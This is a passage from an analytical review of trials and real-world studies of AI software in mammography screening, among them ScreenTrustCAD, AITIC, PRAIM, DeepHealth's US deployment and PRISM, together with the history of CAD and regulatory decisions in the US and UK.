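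This design needs far fewer women than a randomised trial, because most cancers are flagged by everybody and cancel out of the comparison. The Stockholm trial found 269 cancers. Two radiologists accounted for 250 of them, and one radiologist plus software for 261. The difference comes from just 27 cancers, 19 that only the software had flagged and eight that only the second radiologist had flagged. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about

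√(27 / (261 × 250)) = 0.020.

A randomised trial would have different women in each group, so every cancer would add to the chance variation. The same counts would give a standard error of √(1/261 + 1/250), or 0.088. To match the precision of the paired Stockholm trial, which had 55,581 women, a randomised trial would need about 2.1 million.

A paired trial cannot compare interval cancer rates between reading methods. If only the software flags a tumour, doctors treat it, and nobody learns whether it would have surfaced before the next screening after ordinary double reading. The interval cancers that do appear are in women cleared by the combined readings, so they cannot be attributed to any one pathway. For the same reason, a paired trial cannot show whether the extra cancers found at screening reflect earlier detection or overdiagnosis.

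Radiologists may also read differently when another pathway backs them up. They could read less carefully because somebody else will probably catch a tumour they miss, or flag more doubtful cases and leave others to sort them out. The researchers could not measure this because no woman in either trial had ordinary reading only.

### ScreenTrustCAD

Dembrower and colleagues ran the trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital from April 2021 to June 2022, on women aged 40 to 74. The software, Insight MMG, had performed best in their earlier comparison of three commercial products. Its South Korean maker, Lunit, paid some of the hospital's costs. The researchers excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software on such women. The 11 radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience.

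The researchers set the operating threshold in advance, using 6,625 past examinations from the same make of machine. They aimed for one radiologist plus software to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and software | Software alone | Two radiologists and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms flagged | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
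| Biopsies | 386 | 403 | 349 | 414 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 15.3% | 16.8% | 28.6% | 15.7% |

One radiologist plus software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and led to 4% fewer recalls. Dembrower and colleagues call the detection result superior (p = 0.017). They describe their superiority tests as two-sided, but the counts give 0.017 only for a one-sided test. The two-sided value is about 0.034, still below the usual limit of 0.05. The gain of 11 cancers is small, and the firmer conclusion is that one radiologist plus software did not find fewer cancers than two radiologists.

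The non-inferiority margin allowed 15% fewer cancers to be detected. The researchers chose it because the least sensitive quarter of Swedish radiologists had been 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. Software that missed 30 of the 250 cancers could have looked acceptable, though the actual results were much better. For software alone, the confidence interval ran from 7% fewer cancers to 4% more.

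For every 100,000 women screened, replacing one radiologist with software would mean 100,000 fewer readings by radiologists but 1,562 more consensus meetings. If a meeting takes as much time as five readings, the extra meetings would offset about 8% of the time saved.

The software worked well on Philips machines in Stockholm, while Blum and colleagues' Swiss study found that another product performed worst on them. The products differ, and the Stockholm researchers had calibrated theirs on local Philips images.

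### What the consensus meetings did with the software's flags

The table above also shows how the radiologists at the consensus meetings treated suspicions raised by different readers. Subtracting its columns from one another splits the 6,002 flagged mammograms into three groups.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
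| Software only | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 | 21.8% |
| One or both radiologists, not the software | 2,840 | 855 (30.1%) | 23 | 2.7% |
| Software and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61.2%) | 227 | 29.3% |

Women flagged only by a radiologist were about six times as likely to be recalled as women flagged only by the software, but recalls after a software-only flag found cancer eight times as often. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) also reports a higher share of cancers among recalled women when the software had flagged them than when a radiologist had.

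The radiologists at the meetings could see the software's score and marks. They also knew that two colleagues had passed the mammogram, which Dembrower and colleagues think made them more likely to dismiss it. Google's arbitration study had a similar result. The 87 recalls had a high yield of cancers, but the other 1,811 software flags may not have included many, since the panels presumably recalled the most convincing ones. Follow-up of the women who were not recalled would show how many cancers the panels missed.

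The recall rate for software alone is probably too low for the same reason. The software worked alone only in the first reading, and radiologists still decided at the consensus meeting whom to recall. If a clinic used software as its only first reader, the panel would have no radiologists' assessments to guide it. If the panel recalled 40% of the women flagged by the software, the rate at which the Stockholm panels recalled women flagged by at least one radiologist, it would recall about 1,255 women, 23% fewer than after double reading. In the trial's own figures, the fall is 47%.

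Using software as a third reader found the most cancers, but each of the 19 extra cancers required 100 more consensus discussions and four to five more recalls. In the prospective study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, software alone found ten of the 115 cancers, and each of the ten required 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls. A programme short of radiologists would struggle to justify this use.

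Dembrower and colleagues planned a follow-up after 23 months to estimate sensitivity and to examine interval cancers that a reader had flagged but the consensus meeting had dismissed. Their 2025 paper is about recalls and does not report these results.

The hospital replaced one radiologist in its screening programme with software without waiting for the follow-up, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Karin Dembrower said that overtime had ended and that the wait for a clinical mammogram had fallen from five or six weeks to zero. The article relays an announcement from Lunit, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes for these changes.

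### AITIC: two thirds of mammograms without a reader

AITIC stands for Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Program in Córdoba. The trial included 31,301 women screened at the Reina Sofía University Hospital between March 2022 and January 2024, and its results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The trial used Transpara 1.7, the same version as the MASAI trial. According to the registry entry, which Syfrah (2021) reproduces, it enrolled women aged 50 to 71 and excluded those with implants or symptoms.

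In the standard pathway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, without software or a consensus meeting. In the other pathway, the software cleared every mammogram with a score of 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every woman also had the standard reading, so none was cleared by the software alone. The radiologists therefore did more work than usual during the trial, and the saving was calculated from the work the new pathway would require by itself.

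| | Standard double reading | Software pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms read by radiologists | 100% | 36.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Cancer detection rose by 15.2% (roughly 30 more cancers) and recalls by 14.8% (roughly 220 more), so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%. MASAI found 76 more cancers with only 83 more recalls. One possible reason for the difference is that MASAI's radiologists could take doubtful cases to a consensus meeting, while the registry describes the Córdoba readings as done without consensus.

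Recall did not meet the trial's non-inferiority margin, according to the abstract of the *Nature Medicine* paper. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it did. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, the increase in recall would mean about 700 more women called back.

Nearly all of the trial's change in detection and recall came from ordinary 2D mammograms. Among the 17,333 women who had them, the software pathway found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 and recalled 1.3 percentage points more women, or about 28 more cancers and 225 more recalls. Among the 13,968 women who had tomosynthesis, detection and recall remained stable. Clearing exams with low scores would have saved 62.1% of the readings for 2D images and 65.5% for tomosynthesis.

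The overall result therefore averages two different ones. With 2D images, the software pathway found more cancers and recalled more women, while with tomosynthesis it mainly reduced workload. Tomosynthesis may already show radiologists some of the tumours that software helps them see in 2D images. But the tomosynthesis group probably had only about 90 to 100 cancers, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference in detection.

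The 63.6% saving is in the number of readings. The time saved may be smaller, because the remaining mammograms are harder and may take longer to read. The saving also depends on where the software is used, since the same version gave scores of 1 to 7 to 64% of mammograms in Córdoba and 76% in MASAI.

The number of cancers among the mammograms the software cleared is less certain than the other results. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports 11 cancers missed with the software and 54 missed without it, a difference of 43, but the detection rates imply a difference of about 30. The figures would agree if the 11 were only the cancers in cleared mammograms and radiologists missed about 13 others in the mammograms they read with the software.

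If so, about one cleared woman in 1,800 had a cancer that standard reading found. These 11 cancers were 5.6% of all those found by standard reading. In ten of the 11 cases, only one of the two radiologists had noticed the cancer, so these were probably subtle. MASAI's radiologists found one cancer per 5,077 women with the same scores, but there a single radiologist read each mammogram and knew that the score was low. The Córdoba women were also older on average, and with so few cancers, chance may explain some of the difference.

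Detecting the extra cancers in Córdoba looks less clearly beneficial than in MASAI. ScreenPoint Medical reports 35% more in situ cancers and 10.1% more invasive ones, and the invasive cancers in the software pathway were more often small, low-grade and confined to the breast. Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed.

### The argument over clearing mammograms that nobody reads

Many regions have too few radiologists. Chae (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that independent double reading doubles the labour for examinations that are overwhelmingly negative. The editorial discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, in which sending only high-risk images to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

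Of every 1,000 women the software cleared in Córdoba, about 0.55 apparently had cancer. Supporters can also compare this rate with England's roughly 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women after human reading. The software pathway found more cancers overall because radiologists did better with the software's help on the mammograms they still read.

Some of that gain, however, does not require the software to clear mammograms on its own. A programme could give radiologists the software's help on high-scoring mammograms and still have one person read the low-scoring ones, as MASAI did. This would save less work but might catch some of the cancers that the software scores too low. The fair test of clearing is therefore how much extra radiologist time it saves for each additional cancer missed. On the Córdoba figures, if one person read the cleared mammograms, finding each cancer would take about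 1,800 readings, or 36 hours at MASAI's assumed speed of 50 an hour, even if that reader caught every one.

Other data are less favourable to clearing women by software alone. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, includes a 2023 study by Dahlblom in which two radiologists read only the mammograms that software passed on to them. The detection rate was 8.19 per 1,000, about 5% lower than the 8.60 with ordinary double reading, although recalls also fell, from 3.60% to 2.81%. In ScreenTrustCAD, software alone would have cleared 52,419 women, and the radiologists found 23 cancers among them.

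If the software cleared 64% of England's 2.15 million annual screens and the Córdoba rate applied, it would clear about 750 women a year with a cancer that two radiologists would have found. The programme might find more cancers in total, but different women would benefit, and no doctor would have looked at the images of the women whose cancers were missed.

A fall in scores after a machine upgrade would be especially dangerous in such a programme, because the software could begin clearing mammograms that show tumours across a whole region, without a radiologist seeing them. Dembrower and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no quality assurance protocols existed to detect and correct such drift. Spot checks would find few missed cancers, since radiologists would have to read about 18,000 cleared mammograms to find ten.

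Software that reads only the image also does not take account of symptoms the woman reports. Swedish programmes count a cancer as found at screening if she reports a new lump at her appointment, but the software could clear her. Dembrower and colleagues think software should read alone only if a person or a system takes account of symptoms, earlier mammograms and medical history.

The same researchers ask who is medically responsible when no physician has seen the image. A hospital could blame the manufacturer, but ScreenPoint Medical describes Transpara as an aid for physicians interpreting mammograms and states that neither the product's American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. A clinic that copied the Córdoba pathway today would be using the product outside its approved purpose.

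The European Union's AI Act may also prevent software from being the sole reader of a mammogram. Muñoz de la Parte, López Mintegi and colleagues, who work for the Basque health service, interpret the law this way in *Validación y calibración de un sistema de inteligencia artificial*. If they are right, a programme in the EU could replace its second reader with software but could not let software clear women without a human reader.

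Radiologists could lose practice too. If software removed 64% of the 5,000 cases that an English reader must report each year, that reader would see about 1,800 unless the programme employed fewer readers. Cancers would also be far more common among the remaining mammograms. In Córdoba the software pathway found about 20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms read, three times the rate in the whole group, and radiologists recalled about 15% of the women whose mammograms they read. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers recall women more readily when cancers are common, which may have contributed to the extra recalls. New radiologists would also have fewer normal mammograms to learn from.

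### Offering MRI after a normal mammogram

Software scores can also be used to select women for extra tests after radiologists have cleared them. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* traces the idea to a 2020 study by Dembrower and colleagues of 547 women who had cancer and 6,817 who did not. They proposed that no radiologist read the mammograms of women with the lowest scores, and that women with the highest scores have further imaging even after a normal double reading.

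The ScreenTrustMRI trial, published at the end of November 2026, tested the second half of that proposal. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that the researchers ran a program on the mammograms of 59,810 women with normal results at the Karolinska University Hospital. It rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as at high risk of a missed cancer. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an offer of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or to ordinary screening.

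The main outcome was delayed detection within 27 months, meaning an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) gives a rate of 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 with it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 17 women without MRI and three with it. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. At these rates, one woman avoided a delayed diagnosis for every 47 offered MRI.

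Hall also reports that interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 4.1 in DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. The Swedish program selected women at every level of density, and women at higher risk have more interval cancers to prevent. Because the trial populations differed, the gap does not measure how much better the program is than density at choosing whom to scan.

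Among the women whom the program rated as low-risk, the rate of delayed detection was just under 3 per 1,000. Because this group was so large, that rate amounts to about 160 women, compared with roughly 120 expected among all 4,555 high-risk women without MRI. More than half of the delayed diagnoses would therefore remain even if every high-risk woman had an MRI. The researchers have not yet shown an effect on deaths or studied the cost, and the program has no regulatory approval for clinical use.

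## Routine use in the United States and Germany

Radiologists and managers in ordinary clinics decide how to use the software, whereas researchers decided this in advance in the Swedish and Spanish trials. Researchers have to work out the effect of routine use from records, as they did when American clinics used an older generation of software.

### The first generation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammograms, made by R2 Technology, in 1998. It marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that American radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by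 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The United States eventually spent more than $400 million a year on CAD.

The early evidence for CAD came from laboratory studies, which measured how many cancers the programs marked on selected mammograms. Two large studies later used records from ordinary American practice. The first, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. In the second, Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

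| | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities with CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

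After the seven facilities adopted CAD, their radiologists recalled about 30% more women and did 20% more biopsies, but found almost the same number of cancers. The researchers estimated that there were 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. Sensitivity rose, but this could be due to chance because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer.

In Lehman and colleagues' data, CAD no longer led to extra recalls, but it still brought no benefit. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. The confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 16% lower to 15% higher with CAD, which excludes the 20% improvement that the most optimistic supporters claimed. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without.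 Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it covers only a subgroup. Radiologists may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

The programs made too many false marks, nearly 2,000 for every mark on a real cancer by the earlier study's estimate. A radiologist who has to dismiss that many can easily dismiss a correct one too. Missing marks could also mislead radiologists. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it, unless the lesion contained calcifications. The programs marked calcifications readily, which may be why in situ cancers rose in both studies while invasive ones did not.

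*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a British trial of 31,057 women in which one reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers without it found 87.7%. Two readers normally find more cancers than one, so CAD probably helped the single readers, but American clinics did not get the same benefit.

Medicare was still paying for CAD in 2015. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton urged Congress to end this coverage and argued that society should not invest widely in new medical technology until large studies have shown that it works in practice and is worth its cost.

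### How software reaches American clinics now

The 1998 program went through premarket approval, in which a manufacturer has to show that its product is safe and effective in its own right. Current mammography software usually goes through 510(k) clearance, which is less demanding. The manufacturer shows that its program is "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market, called the predicate. The FDA opened this route in 2020 to programs that only mark suspicious areas. The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older product, and no step requires evidence that the product reduces interval cancers.

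Manufacturers mostly submit tests on past mammograms. They run the software alone on cases with known outcomes, and for software that advises radiologists they normally add a reader study. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) cites such a study of software made by the American company DeepHealth. Radiologists' sensitivity was 80.8% without the software and 89.6% with it, while specificity hardly changed (75.1% and 76.0%). As in other reader studies, the radiologists recalled far more women than they would in practice, and the experience with CAD is a reason not to assume that the same improvement will occur in clinics.

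Clearance also limits what the software may do. Most cleared programs assist a radiologist by marking lesions, scoring them or both. Triage software, as the FDA uses the term, changes only the order in which radiologists read examinations, whereas the software in MASAI determined how many radiologists read each one. US federal mammography rules are a further obstacle to independent reading by software, because they require a qualified physician to interpret every examination.

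A manufacturer that changes a cleared program needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the planned changes, the tests each new version must pass and the possible effects on patients. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

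These rules apply to changes in the product itself, not to changes in a clinic's equipment such as the machine upgrades in Scotland.

Transpara, iCAD's ProFound AI, Lunit's Insight MMG and DeepHealth's software are all cleared as aids to radiologists. Other products measure breast density or estimate a woman's risk of cancer in the next few years. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, an overview updated in July 2026, notes that insurers do not pay separately for density software, so it lacks the incentive that helped CAD spread. The overview also estimates that detection software adds 1.0 to 1.4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without generally increasing false positives. False positives did rise in DeepHealth's deployment, described below.

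### Germany: the PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction of a commercial program at 12 German screening sites. The study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, screened between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists read images from five makes of machine. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the program.

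Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, as is usual in Germany, and a consensus conference discussed it if either found it suspicious. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms, about 57%, as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. The alert therefore could not influence the radiologist's first look, as the scores in MASAI could.

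Among the 260,739 women in the software group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same mammograms, so 204 is better taken as an upper limit.

The main comparison was between women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used the software's viewer to report the mammograms and 201,079 women for whom neither had. Radiologists could choose the viewer for each mammogram, and they could see the normal tag before choosing. Some used the software's viewer for mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, because the usual viewer had better zoom tools and consensus conferences were easier if everyone had marked the images in the same program.

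This is selection bias, because how cases ended up in the groups was related to the outcome. The control group contained a higher share of suspicious mammograms, with 46.7% lacking the normal tag compared with 40.6% in the software group, so it would have had more cancers even if the software had no effect. The researchers learned of the habit during data collection and had to replace their planned analysis.

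### How the researchers adjusted for the choice

Eisemann and colleagues estimated a propensity score for each mammogram, the probability that radiologists would read it with the software. They based the score on the normal tag and the reader set (the radiologists who read the mammogram). They then used overlap weighting, which gives a mammogram read with the software a weight of 1 minus its propensity score, and one read without it a weight equal to its score.

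Suppose one pair of radiologists reads 1,000 mammograms tagged normal and 1,000 others, using the software for 900 of the normal-tagged mammograms and 300 of the others. Without weights, 75% of the mammograms in the software group are tagged normal, against 12.5% in the control group. With weights, the normal-tagged mammograms count as 900 × 0.1 = 90 in the software group and 100 × 0.9 = 90 in the control group. The others count as 300 × 0.7 = 210 and 700 × 0.3 = 210. The two groups now have the same mix. The weights also give little influence to radiologists who nearly always or nearly never used the software.

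The estimates in the table depend heavily on the adjustment. The rows that adjust only for the tag are a simple recalculation from the published counts that gives both groups the same share of normal tags.

| | With software | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, no adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted for tag | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted for tag and reader set | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
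| Recalls per 1,000, no adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted for tag | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted for tag and reader set | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

Detection was higher with the software in every version of the analysis, and the confidence interval for the final estimate of the increase runs from 5.7% to 30.8%. The recall result is much less certain. Radiologists using the software recalled clearly more women, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the reader set. The most likely reason is that radiologists with high recall rates used the software more often. If so, the adjustment is right, but the finding that recall did not rise depends entirely on it.

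Eisemann and colleagues found a detection gain of 19.0% when they adjusted for each radiologist separately, and 17.6% when they added age, breast density and screening round. In a placebo analysis, in which the software should have had no effect, the average difference was 0.8%. They conclude that no confounding remained, but a placebo test built on the same model can't detect a cause that the model leaves out.

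One such cause could be differences between mammograms with the same tag. A mammogram is either tagged normal or not, and one that isn't may be slightly unusual or show an obvious tumour. Among mammograms not tagged normal, 3.7% in the software group had a score high enough for the safety net, against 3.3% in the control group. This difference would favour the software unless the adjustment for reader set removes it. If radiologists switched to their usual viewer when they saw something suspicious, that would have had the opposite effect.

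The types of cancer detected also raise doubts. The software group had 0.6 more in situ cancers per 1,000 women, a rise of 68%, but only 0.4 more invasive ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Detection of the most aggressive grade of invasive cancer was 29% lower. An alert that adds findings would not obviously cause this fall, which may reflect chance or remaining differences between the groups. The normal tag may also have made radiologists less careful.

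The data also contain a weak sign of that. Radiologists in the software group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal, compared with the 36 expected at the control group's rate. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, and any cancers the radiologists overlooked would appear only in the two-to-three-year follow-up that the researchers plan.

Radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Part of this difference would exist without the software, since normal mammograms are easier to read. The researchers could not time the control group. They updated the software ten times during the study, including three new versions of the networks, so the results combine several versions of the software.

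### DeepHealth's deployment in the United States

American clinics have only one reader per mammogram, so they can use software to add a second opinion instead of replacing one. Louis and colleagues studied this approach at 109 sites in California, Delaware, Maryland and New York. The software rated each tomosynthesis examination on a four-level scale and marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. If the radiologist did not recall a woman whose score was above a set threshold, a breast imaging specialist reviewed the examination and discussed any concern with the radiologist, who made the final decision. The specialists reviewed 8.0% of examinations.

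The vendor, DeepHealth, ran the study. Seven of the nine authors were employees or shareholders of the company, and the other two were paid consultants. One of the consultants, Diana Buist, had also worked on Lehman and colleagues' critical study of CAD. According to MedTech Spectrum's *RadNet and DeepHealth Study Shows 21.6% Boost in Breast Cancer Detection*, DeepHealth belongs to RadNet, a chain of imaging clinics that offers the same workflow to its patients. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because they have no access to the data and code.

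The researchers compared 370,692 examinations from September 2021 to May 2022, before the software was introduced, with 208,891 from August to December 2022. They left out the first two months of use to give the radiologists time to adapt. The same 96 radiologists read examinations in both periods, with marks from ImageChecker, the CAD product used at the seven facilities in the 2007 study, also available throughout.

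| Women | Cancers found per 1,000, before and with software | Recall rate, before and with software | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.6 and 5.6 | 10.5% and 11.1% | 6 |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 4.5 and 5.4 | 10.5% and 11.0% | 6 |
| Hispanic | 3.4 and 4.1 | 10.8% and 11.8% | 14 |
| White, non-Hispanic | 5.7 and 6.9 | 9.6% and 10.0% | 4 |
| Other | 4.3 and 5.2 | 12.2% and 12.5% | 3 |
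| Breasts not dense | 4.2 and 5.1 | 7.9% and 8.4% | 6 |
| Dense breasts | 5.0 and 6.2 | 13.7% and 14.6% | 8 |

Cancer detection rose by 21.6% overall (95% confidence interval 12.9% to 31.0%), with about six extra recalls for each extra cancer found. That is a good ratio for American screening, which had needed roughly 23 recalls for each cancer before the software, and far better than the 157 estimated for early CAD. There were still about five more false alarms per 1,000 women.

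Louis and colleagues call the benefit equitable because detection rose by 20% to 23% in every group, but these estimates are imprecise. The interval for Hispanic women runs from 0.9% to 47.0%, so their true gain could be almost zero or twice the average. Their recall rate rose the most, with about three times as many extra recalls for each extra cancer detected as among White women. That ratio is uncertain too, and no differences between groups were statistically significant, apart from one in women aged 80 and over. The study is good evidence that detection improved in several groups, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

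A before-and-after comparison avoids PRAIM's problem because the clinics applied the new workflow to every eligible examination, but anything else that changed in 2022 could affect the result. The researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity, breast density and radiologist, and still found a gain of 1.29 cancers per 1,000 (a wide interval, 0.35 to 2.23). They did not adjust for the time since a woman's last mammogram, although Lehman and colleagues had. In the 2007 data, women who had waited 28 months or more had 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, against 4.9 among those who came about once a year. If 10% of women had moved from the second group to the first, detection would have risen by less than 3%, so this alone is unlikely to explain the result.

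The study could not separate the effect of the software's marks from that of the specialist's review, so a clinic that buys only the software cannot assume it will see the same gain. The researchers also did not have enough follow-up to report interval cancers or tumour stage, so it is unknown how many of the extra cancers were clinically important.

### The PRISM trial

Randomisation would remove the main weakness of both studies. American researchers are attempting it in PRISM, the Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography. The University of California's Los Angeles and Davis campuses lead the trial with $16 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (UCLA Health, *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*). It aims to find out whether software helps radiologists detect more cancers and recall fewer women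 unnecessarily (UC Davis Health, 2025). Hannah Milch, one of the trial's leaders, cites the rapid adoption of CAD as a warning (UCLA Health, 2026). The researchers have not yet published results.

The PRISM trial uses Transpara, the product tested in MASAI, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara® Breast AI Selected for $16M PRISM Randomized Controlled Trial in USA* (2025). It plans to include 400,000 examinations at six sites, according to the registry entry reproduced in FindATrial's *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection*. Shortly after each mammogram, a computer randomly assigns the examination to be read with or without the software. Radiologists therefore cannot choose which examinations to read with its help, whereas some in Germany did.

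If half the examinations use the software, each group should contain about 1,060 cancers found at screening, based on Onega and colleagues' American detection rate. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a 13% rise in detection, well below the 21.6% rise that Louis and colleagues report. It has less power for interval cancers. At the American rate of 0.8 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations, each group would have about 160, enough to detect a fall of roughly a quarter but not the 12% fall seen in MASAI.

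The same radiologists will read with and without the software, so habits they pick up from it could affect how they read mammograms without it. The measured benefit will be too small if they learn to notice subtle signs, or too large if they come to depend on the software. Women who return in the second year may be randomised again. Some would have their mammograms read with the software in both years and others in neither, and comparing those groups could show whether it finds cancers earlier or mainly finds additional harmless ones.

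## How Britain is deciding: the 2021 evidence review and the EDITH trial

In Britain, a screening service may not replace a reader with a product just because the product has been approved as a medical device. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises ministers in all four nations, makes recommendations on major changes to screening programmes, according to *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021). To prepare for a proposal to use software, the committee asked researchers at the University of Warwick to review the evidence.

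### The Freeman review

Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, searched the literature from 2010 to May 2021. They included only studies with tests on mammograms from places that had supplied no training data. They left out simulations of software and radiologists working together, because a simulation has to assume how radiologists would behave. Of 4,016 records, 12 studies covering 131,822 women met their criteria. All 12 tested CNNs, and none did so in live screening.

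Three of the studies, with 79,910 women, compared software with the decisions radiologists had made in practice. Of 36 systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two radiologists who reached a consensus. The count is less damning than it sounds, because 32 of the 36 seem to come from the DREAM challenge (31 entries and the ensemble). The other four were Google's system, tested on American mammograms, and three commercial products that a Swedish team tested on the mammograms of 8,805 women, setting each product's threshold to match the first radiologist's specificity.

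| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Best product | 81.9% | 96.6% |
| Second product | 67.4% | 96.7% |
| Third product | 67.0% | 96.6% |
| First radiologist | 77.4% | 96.6% |
| Second radiologist | 80.1% | 97.2% |
| Two radiologists with consensus | 85.0% | 98.5% |

The best product found more cancers than the first radiologist at the same specificity, but it would have raised more than twice as many false alarms as the two radiologists together. The other two products missed a third of the cancers. The Swedish team did not name the products, so a screening service could not have known which one to buy.

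Comparing software alone with the consensus of two readers is a hard test for the software, because the consensus meeting gives the readers a second chance to drop false alarms. Most proposals replace one reader and keep the meeting, but the review included no study of that arrangement in practice.

Software did better than the average radiologist in all five of the smaller comparisons, which were reader studies of 1,086 women in total, 520 of them with cancer. Freeman and colleagues gave these results little weight because the larger studies did not reproduce them. In three studies of triage, software would have spared radiologists 53%, 45% and 50% of the mammograms, but those mammograms contained 10%, 4% and 0% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

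Freeman and colleagues criticised the studies' methods as much as their results. Eight of the 12 studies used collections enriched with cancers, which made up 73.8% of one collection. Seven followed women with normal results for less than two years, although British women wait three years between screens. Only one study used a threshold fixed in advance. Three of the four Swedish studies included largely the same women, so their findings were not independent.

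Freeman and colleagues also criticise tests on past mammograms for differential verification, meaning that only women whom the original radiologists recalled could have a biopsy. A slow-growing tumour that only the software flagged would count as a false alarm if it surfaced after follow-up ended. A harmless tumour that the software would have led doctors to treat would never appear in the data.

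### The committee's decision

In November 2021 the committee decided against using software in the breast screening programme. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) accepts that software might reduce workload, missed cancers and unnecessary recalls, but adds that it might instead increase workload and recalls or find fewer cancers. The committee wanted evidence on these points before it would reconsider:

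- how accurate the software is in British screening, for which no good studies existed
- how readers behave when they work with it, and what happens to women over the whole pathway from mammogram to diagnosis
- which types of cancer it finds
- whether it works equally well in different groups of women, such as ethnic groups.

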